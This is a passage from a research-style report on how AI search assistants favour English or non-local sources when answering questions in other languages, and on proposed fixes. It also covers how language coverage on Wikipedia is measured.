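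But the second column measures language rather than place. Many of the Spanish citations went to Spanish pages on United States government sites, such as MedlinePlus, a health information service. These suit a Spanish speaker in Texas, but someone in Mexico may find that the clinics and telephone numbers are in another country. Ukrainian answers drew heavily on pages that foreign governments had written for refugees, which would help a Ukrainian in Warsaw more than one in Kharkiv.

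The broader measure also misclassifies pages in both directions because it relies on their web addresses, not their text. It counts an English page on an Indian site with an .in address as suitable for a Hindi question, but may not count a Hindi page on a .com site with an address in Latin letters. Some citations are irrelevant to the question in any language. When asked in Hindi how doctors diagnose depression, one product cited a page selling Broadway tickets to *Hamilton*, apparently because the Hamilton scale is a test for depression.

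The percentages also depend on how researchers access the model. When the team repeated the audit through the companies' developer interfaces, using models similar to those behind the products, the suitable share rose to 65.5% in Spanish and 65.1% in Ukrainian but fell to 14.8% in Nepali. The researchers couldn't confirm which models the free products use, so the difference could come from the model or the software around it. Either way, figures from a developer interface are an uncertain guide to what users of the product see, and the BBC test used only such interfaces.

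Kerche and colleagues' method of assigning news outlets to countries avoids many of these errors. It takes far more work, which is probably why most audits rely on the address instead.

### Answers with no sources

A count of citations leaves out every answer that has none. In the mental health audit, ChatGPT gave no sources in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, and Google's AI Overviews gave none in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity almost always gave sources, averaging between 8.6 and 10.2 per answer in all seven languages. The true rates of unsourced answers for ChatGPT and AI Overviews may be higher, because annotators were instructed to repeat a question up to five times if it produced no sources.

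A shortage of local-language text does not explain every missing source. ChatGPT gave no source for almost a quarter of the Japanese answers, even though there is no lack of Japanese web pages about depression and Japanese had the best-localised citations of any language tested.

Some answers lack sources because the model never searched. Web search was optional for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model accessed through OpenAI's developer interface. The model used it for 12.1% of the plain questions and 88.4% of those that ended with a request to list sources. When it didn't search, it still wrote a full answer, averaging more than 1,300 characters.

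In ChatGPT itself, asking for sources made less difference. The average number of citations in English rose from 27.3 to 37.2, but a few extremely long lists accounted for much of that average. The request changed almost nothing for Perplexity and Google. So asking an assistant for its sources, as people are often advised to do, doesn't reliably produce better ones.

The BBC test shows a milder version of the same pattern. Although the prompt always told the assistants to cite, 86% of Hindi answers contained a link, compared with roughly 94% for the American, French and Turkish questions. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that when a search finds too little relevant material, answers have fewer citations and are also worse.

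### Local and national sources in one language

An assistant can fail to use local sources even when the question and the sources are both in English. Britain is a convenient place to check this because its towns have their own councils, police forces and newspapers.

Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, describes a study by Searchable, a company that advises businesses on how to appear in AI answers. Searchable asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and two of Google's AI search features 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities, on topics such as crime, planning, housing, roads and council decisions. It used 30,000 prompts in all, so it must have asked each tool each question about each place roughly three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations to about 10,000 websites.

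ChatGPT used council or government sites for 81.3% of the questions and local news sites for 0.9%. It was still finding local sources, since a council's own website is local, and for a question like the water connection fee in Chandanpura it is the source the user needs. The police pages that appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime came from forces that each cover a particular part of the country. Local journalism, which ChatGPT rarely used, matters for different questions, such as whether residents objected to a decision that the council reports as settled.

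The "council or government" category is a little too broad to settle the point because it can include national government sites. Waugh also reports that local newspapers received 21.2% of some set of citations and national newspapers 18.8%, without explaining how this fits with the 0.9%. The larger percentages may cover only citations to newspapers or only some of the questions. Wales Online was the only local title among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most. It ranked 18th, below Wikipedia and Facebook, which the researchers apparently counted as news sources.

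Searchable sells advice on what it measured, and Peec AI, which counted ChatGPT's English background queries, is in a similar business. Their figures are weak support even if neither company distorted anything, because such firms choose prompts that interest their customers, and a figure that can't be reconciled with another in the same article is hard to rely on. Peec AI's percentage is also a share of searches rather than sources, and an English query can return a Polish page.

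For news, commercial arrangements also affect which outlets appear. *Revealed* (2026), an analysis of 100 news queries by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT's three main sources were the *Guardian*, Reuters and the *Independent*. According to Suzgun and colleagues' summary, the BBC did not appear in ChatGPT's answers at all. IPPR points out that AI companies pay some publishers, use the work of others for free, and leave out sites that block them. A British user can therefore get answers to British questions that don't draw on the country's largest news organisation, for reasons unrelated to language.

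An older American example shows a worse outcome. In November 2024, the Florida-based journalism institute Poynter (2024) asked the newly launched ChatGPT search "Who should I vote for?" and received recommendations on Florida's ballot measures from *Reason*, a national libertarian magazine. The answer was in the right language and about the right state, but a reader might have wanted to know that the source had a political position and no particular connection to Florida. These products can change a lot in two years, so the example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how often it occurs now.

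### Whether foreign sources lead to wrong answers

Of these audits, only the BBC test scored answers as well as counting sources. Average accuracy was 91.3% for the US and Canada, 90.0% for Turkish, 89.9% for Russian, 89.2% for Arabic, 88.9% for French and 79.3% for Hindi. Hindi scores ranged from 90.0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 54.6% for GPT-4o mini, an older and much weaker model. Without GPT-4o mini, the Hindi average is still only about 84%, against 92% to 95% for the other groups.

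Four of the five non-English services came within 2.4 percentage points of English, and English sites were prominent in the citations for all of them. This suggests a problem specific to Hindi search rather than a general penalty for asking in another language.

Differences in topic explain part of the Hindi gap. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories than the other services do, and such stories were harder for the assistants in every language. When the researchers compared questions on the same topic, the gap became smaller but remained.

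The question format might also partly explain the close results outside Hindi, because an assistant given five options can eliminate the implausible ones. When the researchers repeated the test without options on one day in April 2026, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 points, though on only 25 questions. People who ask an assistant about their town don't supply five possible answers, so they should expect accuracy closer to 71%. It could be even lower, because the BBC is easier to find than a district newspaper.

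Three language models classified the 1,497 wrong answers, with the majority deciding.

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant enough | 581 | 38.8% |
| Used a source on the topic that gave different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in a form that could not be scored | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, body or place | 67 | 4.5% |
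| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The three models gave the same label to just over half of the errors, and no human checked a sample of the labels, so the shares are approximate. The top two rows concern thin evidence. Errors in the first row tended to involve small local details. In Hindi, these were often incidents in villages, local administration or remarks by people the English-language press had not covered. A coverage statement would be most useful in these cases.

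The second row includes cases where an English page replaced a Hindi one, so its size in Hindi gives a rough idea of the harm. The models made about 434 errors in 2,100 Hindi answers, and 38.5% of them, or about 167, fell in this category. So roughly 8% of all Hindi answers were wrong because the assistant used a source that covered the topic but differed on the detail, compared with a little over 4% in French. An unknown part of the Hindi 8% came from English pages. The rest came from sources that covered the wrong period or group, which can happen in any language.

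The researchers' published examples show how hard it is to separate these causes. They chose five wrong answers to non-English questions to illustrate models turning to English sources. The Arabic example fits best. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had to evacuate about 180,000 people from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 put the number at 50,000, citing a Ukrainian news agency and an English-language site about North Africa, and then chose 10,000 from the answer options. But in the Turkish example GPT-5 cited *Sözcü*, a Turkish newspaper, and still gave the wrong year for a ceremony, and in the Russian example it relied on Kavkaz.Realii, a Russian-language news site.

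The researchers' main Hindi example, a question about what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian, is also less clear than it first appears. GPT-5 answered 10% instead of BBC Hindi's 7%, but it cited a page with an Indian web address (sagarsandesh.in), though the page may well have been in English. The question itself is not local, since its answer is the same wherever one asks.

In the French example, the English sources were arguably more local than the French one. The question was how much land Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese woman taken to America as a captive, administered in Florida from 1813. BBC Afrique reported about two hectares. Grok 4 answered 141 hectares after consulting Wikipedia, the US National Park Service and the academic library JSTOR, and the researchers remark that it used no French source. But the National Park Service is closer to the records of land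 in Florida than a broadcaster in London is. Grok had found the original grant of five acres, which is two hectares, but used a later, larger one. A notice that all its sources were in English would have been accurate, but it would have misled the reader about what went wrong.

AI models often answer local questions incorrectly even in English. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 model set-ups from 2025 or earlier on 14,782 questions about 526 counties in the United States. The questions came from census statistics, local news and Reddit forums for particular towns. One question was what year scientists began monitoring a glacier in Montana. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, answered 56.8% of the non-numerical questions correctly. On numerical questions, such as a county's median household income, no system got more than 15.5% right.

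The numerical scores may understate the models' accuracy. An answer had to be within 2% of the official figure, and the sample question about household income doesn't specify a year, so a correct figure from another year's survey could be marked wrong. All the models are also at least a year old. But the non-numerical results still show that an assistant can fail on questions about a small place even when the question and sources are in English and the user speaks English.

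Web search helped less than one would expect. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on non-numerical questions by 4.3 points, from 52.5% to 56.8%. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points, but they compare the model with a smaller one, Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 35.6% when it searched, and the researchers suggest that it handled poor search results badly. They did not record which pages the models used, so it is unclear whether the wrong answers came from national websites, pages about other counties, or no useful page at all.

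### From citation counts to a rule for disclosure

The audits make it very likely that answers in other languages often rely on English pages, and that how often this happens varies greatly by language, country and product. They don't establish how many people this affects. The only estimate of demand, from Searchable, is that up to 10% of prompts about news concern local news. That estimate leaves out questions about fees, offices, clinics and shops. Nobody has sampled real local questions from Hindi or Twi speakers and traced the sources of the answers.

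Hindi answers in the mental health audit had about ten citations on average, and nearly two-thirds of them seemed unsuited to the language. If assistants had to add a notice whenever any source was in another language, almost every Hindi answer with sources would carry one. A rule that applied only when no source came from the right country would produce far fewer notices. The published totals don't show how many, because they count citations across all answers rather than answers with no local citation.

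The evidence that using English sources causes errors is weaker than the evidence of how often it happens. To show that it causes errors, researchers would need to compare the accuracy of answers that used English sources with that of similar answers that used local-language sources. The BBC test has the data for this comparison, apart from the untraceable Gemini links, but the published results give sources and accuracy separately. The health audits did not check whether the answers were right. The BBC and European Broadcasting Union's audit of news answers does not provide the comparison either. Suzgun and colleagues quote a report on that work as finding significant problems in 51% of answers about BBC content, but this figure covers faults of every kind and is not broken down by language.

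None of these researchers recorded whether the assistants told users what language their sources were in, or that a search had found few local sources. Zha and Chang came closest. They used a language model to score each American and Chinese overview for safety warnings and advice to see a doctor, and they could have added an item about sources. Nobody knows how often assistants already make such statements. Finding out would take little work, because Suzgun and colleagues have released the outputs of the BBC test, and Nguyen and colleagues have published the full text of the 1,140 answers they collected through developer interfaces.

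## Why systems favour English documents, and how far this can be repaired

When asked a question in Hindi, an assistant may use English pages because its search ranks them higher, because the model selects them from mixed-language results, or because no relevant Hindi pages exist. Audits of live products can't distinguish between these causes because they record only the links in the final answer. Researchers have separated the causes in laboratory tests, mostly using Wikipedia articles and models that anyone can download. Developers can correct a biased ranking but not a lack of Hindi sources, so the cause matters for disclosure.

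### How language affects ranking

Suppose a search system places a French article tenth, but places an English translation of the same article second. The content is the same, so the language probably made the difference. Park and Lee built a measure on this idea. For each question they retrieved a ranked list of documents, translated every document that was not in the question's language into a chosen target language, and ranked the documents again. They then compared the places that the translated documents gained with the most they could have gained, which is what would happen if each one reached first place:

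score = 100 × (total places gained) / (sum of each translated document's original rank minus 1)

A document that falls counts as zero, and the final score is the average over all questions.

For example, suppose a search on a Korean question returns five documents, with a French one in third place and a Japanese one in fifth. Together they could gain at most 2 + 4 = 6 places. When both are translated into Korean, the French document rises to first and the Japanese one to fourth, a gain of 3 of the 6 possible places and a score of 50. When both are translated into English, the French document rises only to second and the Japanese one stays fifth, a gain of 1 place and a score of 17. The system therefore favours Korean over English for this question.

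In the real test, which covered about 2,700 questions and eight languages, English documents usually gave higher scores. For French questions, the score was 43.2 with documents translated into French and 47.2 with documents translated into English. For Portuguese questions, the scores were 39.2 and 46.6. English had a much smaller lead for Korean, Chinese and Japanese questions.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because falls count as zero and even a random reshuffle would produce a positive score. Park and Lee used a small translation model for the main test, then repeated it on 100 questions with a stronger translator, GPT-4o-mini. In the repeat, Korean documents scored higher than English ones for Korean questions, by 47.2 to 42.6, while English documents still scored higher for French and Spanish questions. Poor translation into Korean may therefore explain why English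 documents had led for Korean questions in the main test.

### Preference and the location of evidence

Park and Lee, with two co-authors, later challenged their own measure. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked which editions of Wikipedia contained the page that answers each test question. The questions were originally in English, and English Wikipedia had the page in 73.3% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Japanese Wikipedia and 0.8% for Korean Wikipedia. An unbiased system would return mostly English pages on such a test by finding the right ones.

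To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicted the score for each pair of languages from facts about the test, including how many pages the collection had in each language, how often that language appeared among the top 50 results, how often it had the right page, and how many questions concerned a region where people speak it. They treated the part of the score that the regression could not predict as the system's real preference. The scores below are averages over three ranking models.

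| Language of question | Own language, before | English, before | Own language, after | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| French | 43.7 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| Italian | 41.7 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 40.7 |

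Park and colleagues conclude that the preference for English largely disappears and that systems favour documents in the language of the question. The table supports this for Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese. For Korean questions, systems no longer favour English either, but Japanese documents score very slightly higher than Korean ones. English still ranks first for French, Italian and Spanish questions, though its lead over the question's own language has shrunk from 4–6 points to 1–2.5.

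The correction may also remove too much. If a system favours English, English pages will appear more often among its top 50 results, so subtracting the effect of those appearances subtracts part of the preference. English also has the most pages and the most right answers in this test. With only a few dozen language pairs, a regression can't easily distinguish a system that favours English from one that retrieves English pages because they contain the answers. The location of the evidence clearly explains a good part of the measured preference, but nobody yet knows how much.

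For local questions, the more important point is that nearly every test question with a known answer page has that page in English Wikipedia, which is the opposite of the situation in Chandanpura. The scores therefore can't show how a search system would rank a Hindi municipal notice against an English page about Lucknow.

### When only the cited document changes language

A model can receive a relevant document and still not cite it. Ki and colleagues tested this by changing only the language of one document.

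The experiment began with 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with a few relevant English documents that human annotators had collected. Google Translate produced versions of the documents in eight other languages. OpenAI's o3 model then wrote a short English report on each question, citing one supporting document by number at the end of each sentence. Three other models checked that the cited document was the best match, and a separate classifier checked that it supported the sentence. After these checks, 792 sentences remained.

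Each model under test received the question, the documents and one of these sentences with the citation number missing, and had to supply the number. In the baseline run every document was in English. In the others, the document that deserved the citation was in another language, such as Swahili, and the rest stayed in English. Accuracy, Acc(ℓ), is the share of sentences for which the model gave the right number when the cited document was in language ℓ. The gap for that language is:

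Δ(ℓ) = Acc(ℓ) − Acc(English)

Llama-3.3 70B, a model from Meta, was right 85.9% of the time when the document was in English and 67.3% when it was in Swahili, a drop of 18.6 points. All six models did worse in all eight languages than in English. The average loss was about 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. Hindi was not tested, and its closest relative in the test was Bengali. Models lost the most accuracy when the translated document was in the middle of the list.

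Some of the gap comes from the mixture of languages. When the researchers also translated the other documents into Swahili, Llama-3.3's accuracy rose to 76.3%, closing about half the gap. A real search for a Hindi question will often return documents in a mixture of languages.

The first test used English questions, so it could not separate a preference for English from a preference for the question's language. Ki and colleagues therefore translated the questions too, and had o3 write its reports in the language of the question. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the others were in English. Models seem to favour the question's language, even when it isn't English.

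This tendency somewhat helps the resident of Chandanpura, who asks in Hindi, because a Hindi notice that survives the ranking has a good chance of being cited. For someone in Seoul who asks in English, it works against the Korean sources in their results, and it may contribute to the low share of local sources that Zha and Chang found for English searches in South Korea.

If models favour documents in the language of the question, two people in one town could get different answers by asking in different languages. Park and Lee cite a study of this, *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2025), as evidence that language preference makes answers inconsistent. According to Ki and colleagues, the study measured how much information the outputs shared. They object that such overlap doesn't directly show whether an answer is correct, so their own test starts from citations they have already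 checked.

### Whether translation explains the gap

In the first test the English documents were originals and all the others were machine translations, so the models may simply have struggled with bad translations. Ki and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Estimated translation quality had almost no correlation with accuracy across documents, and English still came first when they used a second translation system.

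The second translation system, however, changed the order of the other languages and produced much larger gaps. Arabic came last for every model, and Llama-3.3's accuracy for Arabic documents fell from 67.3% with Google Translate to 21.1%. English came first both times, but the size of its lead evidently depends on the translator, so none of the percentages is a fixed property of a model.

The researchers also sampled 100 questions per language that people had originally written in that language, along with matching original documents. They tested each model with those documents and with English translations of them. Every model did better with the originals. In Bengali, Llama-3.3 scored 81.1% with the originals and 66.2% with the translations. But here the English text was the translation, so the comparison has the same weakness in reverse. The test with translated questions is more convincing,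 because models often did better there with a machine-translated document than with the English original.

Shared wording remains a possible explanation for the bias in all of these tests. The model o3 wrote each sentence from documents in the question's language and may have reused their wording. A sentence based on an English text is easier to match to that text than to a Swahili version of it. An assistant that cites as it writes does not have to do this matching, so its bias could be smaller.

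The preference also looks weaker when only one document is relevant. Ki and colleagues gave models one relevant and one irrelevant document. When both were in English, Llama-3.3 cited the relevant one 97.4% of the time. When the relevant one was translated and the other stayed in English, it did so 92.6% to 96.1% of the time, depending on the language. That is one to five more errors per hundred, which hardly fits the researchers' statement that models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents. A small model, Qwen-3 8B, did much worse, falling from 83.1% to 71.0% when the relevant document was in Swahili. The models behind current assistants are larger and newer than any of the six tested, so for them this stage is probably a minor cause of English citations.

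### Answers from memory

If an assistant doesn't search, there is no ranking to correct, and any bias comes from its training. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) measured this bias with LocQA, a set of 44 questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and "When does the tax year end?" The questions name no place, so their language was the only clue to where the user might be. Annotators translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, and supplied the right answers for 49 places where people speak those languages, which gave 2,156 pairs of question and place.

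The researchers asked 32 models each question and counted how often the response included the answer for the United States. Some of these matches are coincidences. In the LocQA data, for instance, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. They therefore subtracted the rate they would expect from such overlaps:

US bias = observed share of responses with the US answer − expected share

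Across the 11 languages other than English, the average observed share was 50% and the expected share 26%, so the bias was 24 percentage points. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

The average overstates the problem because it counts every response that includes the American answer, even alongside the correct local one. In the largest group, 17.5% of responses, the model gave both. Asked in Korean for "my international phone code", one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan, which is a reasonable reply to someone whose location is unknown. In another 8.7%, the model gave an answer that was valid in the United States and in some of the other countries where the language is spoken. For example, 911 works for a Spanish speaker in Mexico but not in Spain. The model replaced the local answer altogether in only 6.5% of responses, as when one model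 was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed and gave the date of the American one.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, increased the US bias in every family of models tested. Tuned models also gave more answers per question, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). Tuning seems to teach models to list answers for several countries, usually including the United States. Such lists also helped some neglected places, since tuning tended to reduce the imbalance between countries that share a language.

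That imbalance follows population. In Spanish, models favoured answers for Mexico, Spain and Argentina over those for Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared only countries, but if the same pattern holds within a country, a model answering from memory will tend to give Lucknow's fee rather than Chandanpura's.

Naming the place removes the ambiguity but not all of the bias. When the researchers added a label such as "Locale: Mexico", the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers. In *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) expanded 3,000 English questions into eight languages and had people check which answers vary from place to place. They found notable failures on the questions with varying answers in all five models they tested, and attribute the problem partly to uneven training data. More balanced training might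 help with tax years and emergency numbers, but it can't teach a model a fee that a council set after the model was trained.

### Two repairs to multilingual search

Park and Lee proposed a repair called DKM-RAG (Dual Knowledge Multilingual RAG). It retrieves passages in several languages and translates them into the language of the question. A language model then rewrites each translated passage, using its own knowledge to remove repetition and highlight what is relevant. The model that writes the answer receives both the translated and the rewritten passages.

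Each answer's score was the share of three-character sequences in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer. With Aya Expanse 8B, one of the four models tested, Korean questions scored 40.6 with the passages in their original languages, 49.7 with all the passages in Korean, and 55.0 with the full method. The corresponding scores for Chinese questions were 32.6, 38.3 and 44.6. English questions started at 80.1 and gained only 2.5 points.

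The method has not improved scores for every model. When Park and colleagues retested it with larger models, it raised the average score for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 43.8 to 45.8 and for DeepSeek-v3.1 from 45.5 to 50.0, but lowered it for Qwen3-235B from 51.3 to 49.1.

The rewriting step is also risky for local questions. A model can use what it learned in training to correct a poor passage on a well-known subject, but it will have learned almost nothing about Chandanpura's water charges. It could add Lucknow's figure to a passage that had none, and the answer would then seem to come from a retrieved document. Rewriting could raise average scores and still make thin evidence harder to notice.

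The second method, DELTA, changes the query, not the documents. A language model translates the question into English and generates likely page titles, alternative names and a hint about the region. DELTA joins these to the original question in one long query, and repeats parts of it to control the balance between languages. If the model links the question to a particular culture or region with high confidence, DELTA includes the original wording up to three times. Otherwise, it includes the English version twice. For a Korean question about when South Korea last hosted the Olympics, the query contained the Korean wording three times and the English once.

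The table gives average scores for the seven languages other than English in the test: Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Thai.

| Model | Original question | English translation | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 48.6 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 58.0 |

DELTA did best on average with all three models, and it doesn't require translating documents. The benefit varies by language, though. With Qwen3-235B, the Korean score rose from 40.1 to 63.3, while Spanish and German fell by about a point and English fell from 70.1 to 63.9.

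About three-quarters of the improvement comes from translating the question into English, which works because the right pages are mostly in English. DELTA's extra cues also help find English pages. In 1,235 of 16,828 cases, DELTA found a correct page that the translated question alone had missed, and the local names and titles seem to have made the match with English articles more precise.

So a repair can make answers more accurate without making their sources more local. A Korean speaker using this system would get better answers, often still from English Wikipedia, and a rule requiring assistants to disclose a source's language would apply about as often as before. This strengthens the argument that a source's language is a poor warning sign of an inaccurate answer. The repair doesn't help with questions that English pages don't answer.

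### Searching in several languages at once

Search agents can run many searches for one question, in any relevant language, but in tests they still did worse when the evidence was not all in English. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 830 difficult questions, keeping the questions in English and translating the evidence, using 12 languages that range from English, Chinese and Spanish to Yoruba and Wolof. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a strong multilingual retriever, answered 64.7% of the questions correctly with the original English documents, 48.8% with the evidence spread at random over the 12 languages, and 42.3% when all the evidence for each question was in a single assigned language. It also searched more, 35 times per question instead of 29, but this did not make up the loss.

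The type of search made a large difference. With traditional word matching, the same agent's score fell from 45.1% to 17.5%, because an English query shares few words with a Yoruba page. Developers can avoid much of this drop with a retriever that compares meanings across languages, but the best one tested still found less of the evidence after translation.

Lu and colleagues then gave some agents all the evidence directly, which shows how well they would do with a perfect search. When the evidence for each question was in one assigned language, the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 15.2% to 85.3%. With the original English documents, it rose from 38.1% to 94.7%. Most failures therefore come from not finding the evidence, which supports the case for repairing search first. But about 9 points of the difference between languages remained even when the agent had every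 document it needed.

These questions are much harder than asking about a connection fee, and the foreign evidence was machine-translated. The test is also closer to an English speaker's search for foreign documents than to a Hindi speaker's search for Hindi ones. The results suggest only that a better retriever won't remove the whole difference.

Agents can also fail after searching in the right languages. In 32.3% of the classifiable failures on the puzzles by Zeng and colleagues, the agent had used every language it needed but did not find or connect all the linking pages. Changing the language of the question shifted one model's accuracy by as much as 11.5 points, but neither English nor Chinese was best for every model, so a developer can't fix the problem by always searching in English.

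*MARS* takes a more practical approach to names. Its search tool can return titles and alternative names that occur in the collection, including some it recovers after a search finds nothing. The agent can then use these in its next query. A similar tool might help an assistant searching for "Chandanpura" find a page that spells the town "Chandan Pura".

### Which thin results repair can reach

Better search helps most when the evidence is online but the assistant has missed it. If Chandanpura's notice ranks thirtieth because the query used an everyday word for "fee", searching with several wordings and spellings could bring it into the top five. If the page uses an old font, the search engine can convert the text. The experiments show large gains from fixing this kind of failure, though none of them used municipal websites. The Hindi gap that Suzgun and colleagues found in commercial assistants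 shows that much of this work remains to be done.

Even an empty result may be the fault of the search engine. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares two search services on queries about clinical cases.

Google returned no source for 54.8% of the Basque searches and 31.4% of the Kazakh ones, but it returned at least one for every English search. A search tool from the company Cohere returned no source for 17.7% of the Basque searches and 22.1% of the Kazakh ones. The web therefore had something in Basque for many of the searches where Google found nothing, although some of the pages that Cohere's tool returned may have been irrelevant. Even with Cohere's tool, roughly one in five searches in these two languages returned no source.

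Sometimes the search has found the one page that settles the matter, such as the council's resolution, and the developer only has to make sure that the model uses it. Ki and colleagues' results suggest that the model usually will if the page is in the language of the question and the other pages are clearly less relevant.

When the assistant can't reach the evidence, an AI company can't repair the problem alone. If a government website rejects foreign visitors, its owner would have to admit the crawler, or the company would have to obtain the pages from within India. If a notice exists only on paper, someone has to scan it or type it in. These repairs depend on thousands of public offices.

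If nobody has published the fee in Hindi but an official English schedule lists it, an assistant can answer the resident's question by translating the schedule well. If the fee is only a figure that a clerk quotes at the counter, the assistant has nothing to retrieve or translate, and making up a plausible number would make things worse.

Repair may therefore make disclosure unnecessary when search has missed relevant pages, but not when the evidence is out of reach or was never published. The search experiments don't show what a repaired assistant would do in those last two cases, because their questions were chosen to have answers. Separate tests are needed to show whether models admit that they found nothing relevant.

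Improving search also makes a coverage statement more informative, because an empty result is stronger evidence that no notice exists when the search can find most existing notices, as the earlier calculation for Chandanpura showed. If a developer improves Hindi search, the assistant will need to say "I found no page from the municipality" less often, and the resident will have more reason to take that statement seriously.

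## Measuring what exists in each language

If an assistant finds nothing in Hindi about Chandanpura's water charges, the search alone can't show whether the assistant missed a page or nobody published one. A record of what exists in Hindi on each subject would help. Researchers have come closest to building one for Wikipedia, which has editions in more than 300 languages. Anyone can download its articles, and a shared database links those on the same subject across languages. No edition is likely to list a small town's connection fee, so measuring Wikipedia can only indicate how well a language covers a kind of subject, such as small towns in Uttar Pradesh.

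### What Wikimedia counts

In January 2019, researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, saw a need for an index of what the encyclopedia lacks. They released a first draft of a taxonomy in July 2020 and reviewed more than 250 references for the second draft. The taxonomy separates gaps among readers, gaps among contributors and gaps in content. Wikimedia Research's *Knowledge Gaps* (2019) had already divided content gaps into selection (whether an article exists), extent (how much it covers) and framing (how it presents the subject).

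The later metrics deal only with selection and extent. Meta-Wiki's *Knowledge Gaps Index/Measurement/Content*, a page on the site where Wikimedia coordinates its projects, describes monthly figures for each edition, grouped by categories such as geography and gender. They include the number of articles in a category and the share that are of standard quality. To qualify, an article must meet at least five of six criteria:

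- a length of at least 8 kB
- at least one category
- at least seven sections
- at least one image
- at least four references
- at least two links to other pages on the wiki

These criteria describe an article's structure, and a raw machine translation of a long English article could meet all six. The minimum length also favours some scripts. A Devanagari character usually takes three bytes to store and a Latin letter takes one, so an article needs about 8,000 characters to reach 8 kB in English but only about 3,000 in Hindi.

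Wikimedia has not finished its metric for gaps between languages. One proposal is to count how many articles each edition has from a list of 1,000 that every Wikipedia should have. The team put this on hold in July 2025 until colleagues could agree on a new definition of "vital articles", according to *Add vital-article language gap to Content Gap Metrics*, an entry in Phabricator, the foundation's task tracker.

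Such a list covers subjects of worldwide importance. In the team's working notes, *Language Gap metrics brainstorming* (2024), one member calls local knowledge "the harder part", because other languages probably won't cover it. If no edition has an article on Chandanpura's waterworks, comparing editions won't show that one is missing.

### Articles that exist in only one language

In *Wikipedia Cultural Diversity Dataset*, Miquel-Ribé and Laniado (2019) set out to identify the articles in each Wikipedia language edition that concern its own language and places. They first matched each language to the territories where it is native or official, which for Catalan are Andorra and the Spanish regions of Catalonia, Valencia and the Balearic Islands.

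An article counts as local if its coordinates fall in one of these territories or its title contains a word such as the territory's name. It also counts if Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts, records a strong connection, such as a person's place of birth. Weaker signs, such as a person's employer or a category like "Italian cheeses", make an article only a candidate. A classifier trained on the clear cases then sorts the candidates, relying heavily on how many of an article's links lead to other local articles. One person checked 200 articles in each of ten editions and found average rates of 2.7% for false positives and 3.3% for false negatives.

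In the researchers' earlier work on the 40 largest Wikipedia editions, local articles made up 25% of the content on average, and most had no equivalent in other editions. The definition of local content is broad, so an article about a scientist born in Barcelona who spent a whole career in Boston counts as Catalan content. The percentage also measures local content's share of an edition, not the amount. A Wikipedia of 1,000 articles with 40% on local subjects has 400 local articles, while one of a million articles with 20% has 200,000.

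The researchers counted 90 territories for English, including former colonies where it is still an official language. An article about an Indian town therefore presumably counts as local content for both English and Hindi, and an overall figure for English can't show how well English content covers any one country.

Even so, if most local articles have no equivalent elsewhere, English Wikipedia can't contain everything in the other editions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *WikiGap* that the belief that it does is common, even among researchers who use Wikipedia to train language models. They call this the "English-as-superset" assumption, a term from earlier work by Brent Hecht. In a 2011 survey they cite, 93% of Wikipedia editors said they read the English edition, though English was a primary language for only 52%.

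The references differ between editions too. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, analysed more than 5.4 million research publications that these editions cite. English Wikipedia doesn't cite about 2.3 million of them, or more than two-fifths. Many of those 2.3 million may be in English, so the count doesn't measure how much research exists in each language. But it shows that someone who reads only English Wikipedia misses many sources that editors of other editions considered relevant.

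English Wikipedia had the answer page for most of Park and colleagues' test questions, but those questions were originally in English, and questions from Chandanpura would be a different sample.

### Comparing articles fact by fact

Two editions can both have an article on a subject and still give different facts about it. InfoGap, a method that Farhan Samir and colleagues developed, finds these differences automatically. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

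1. A language model splits each paragraph of both articles into short factual statements.
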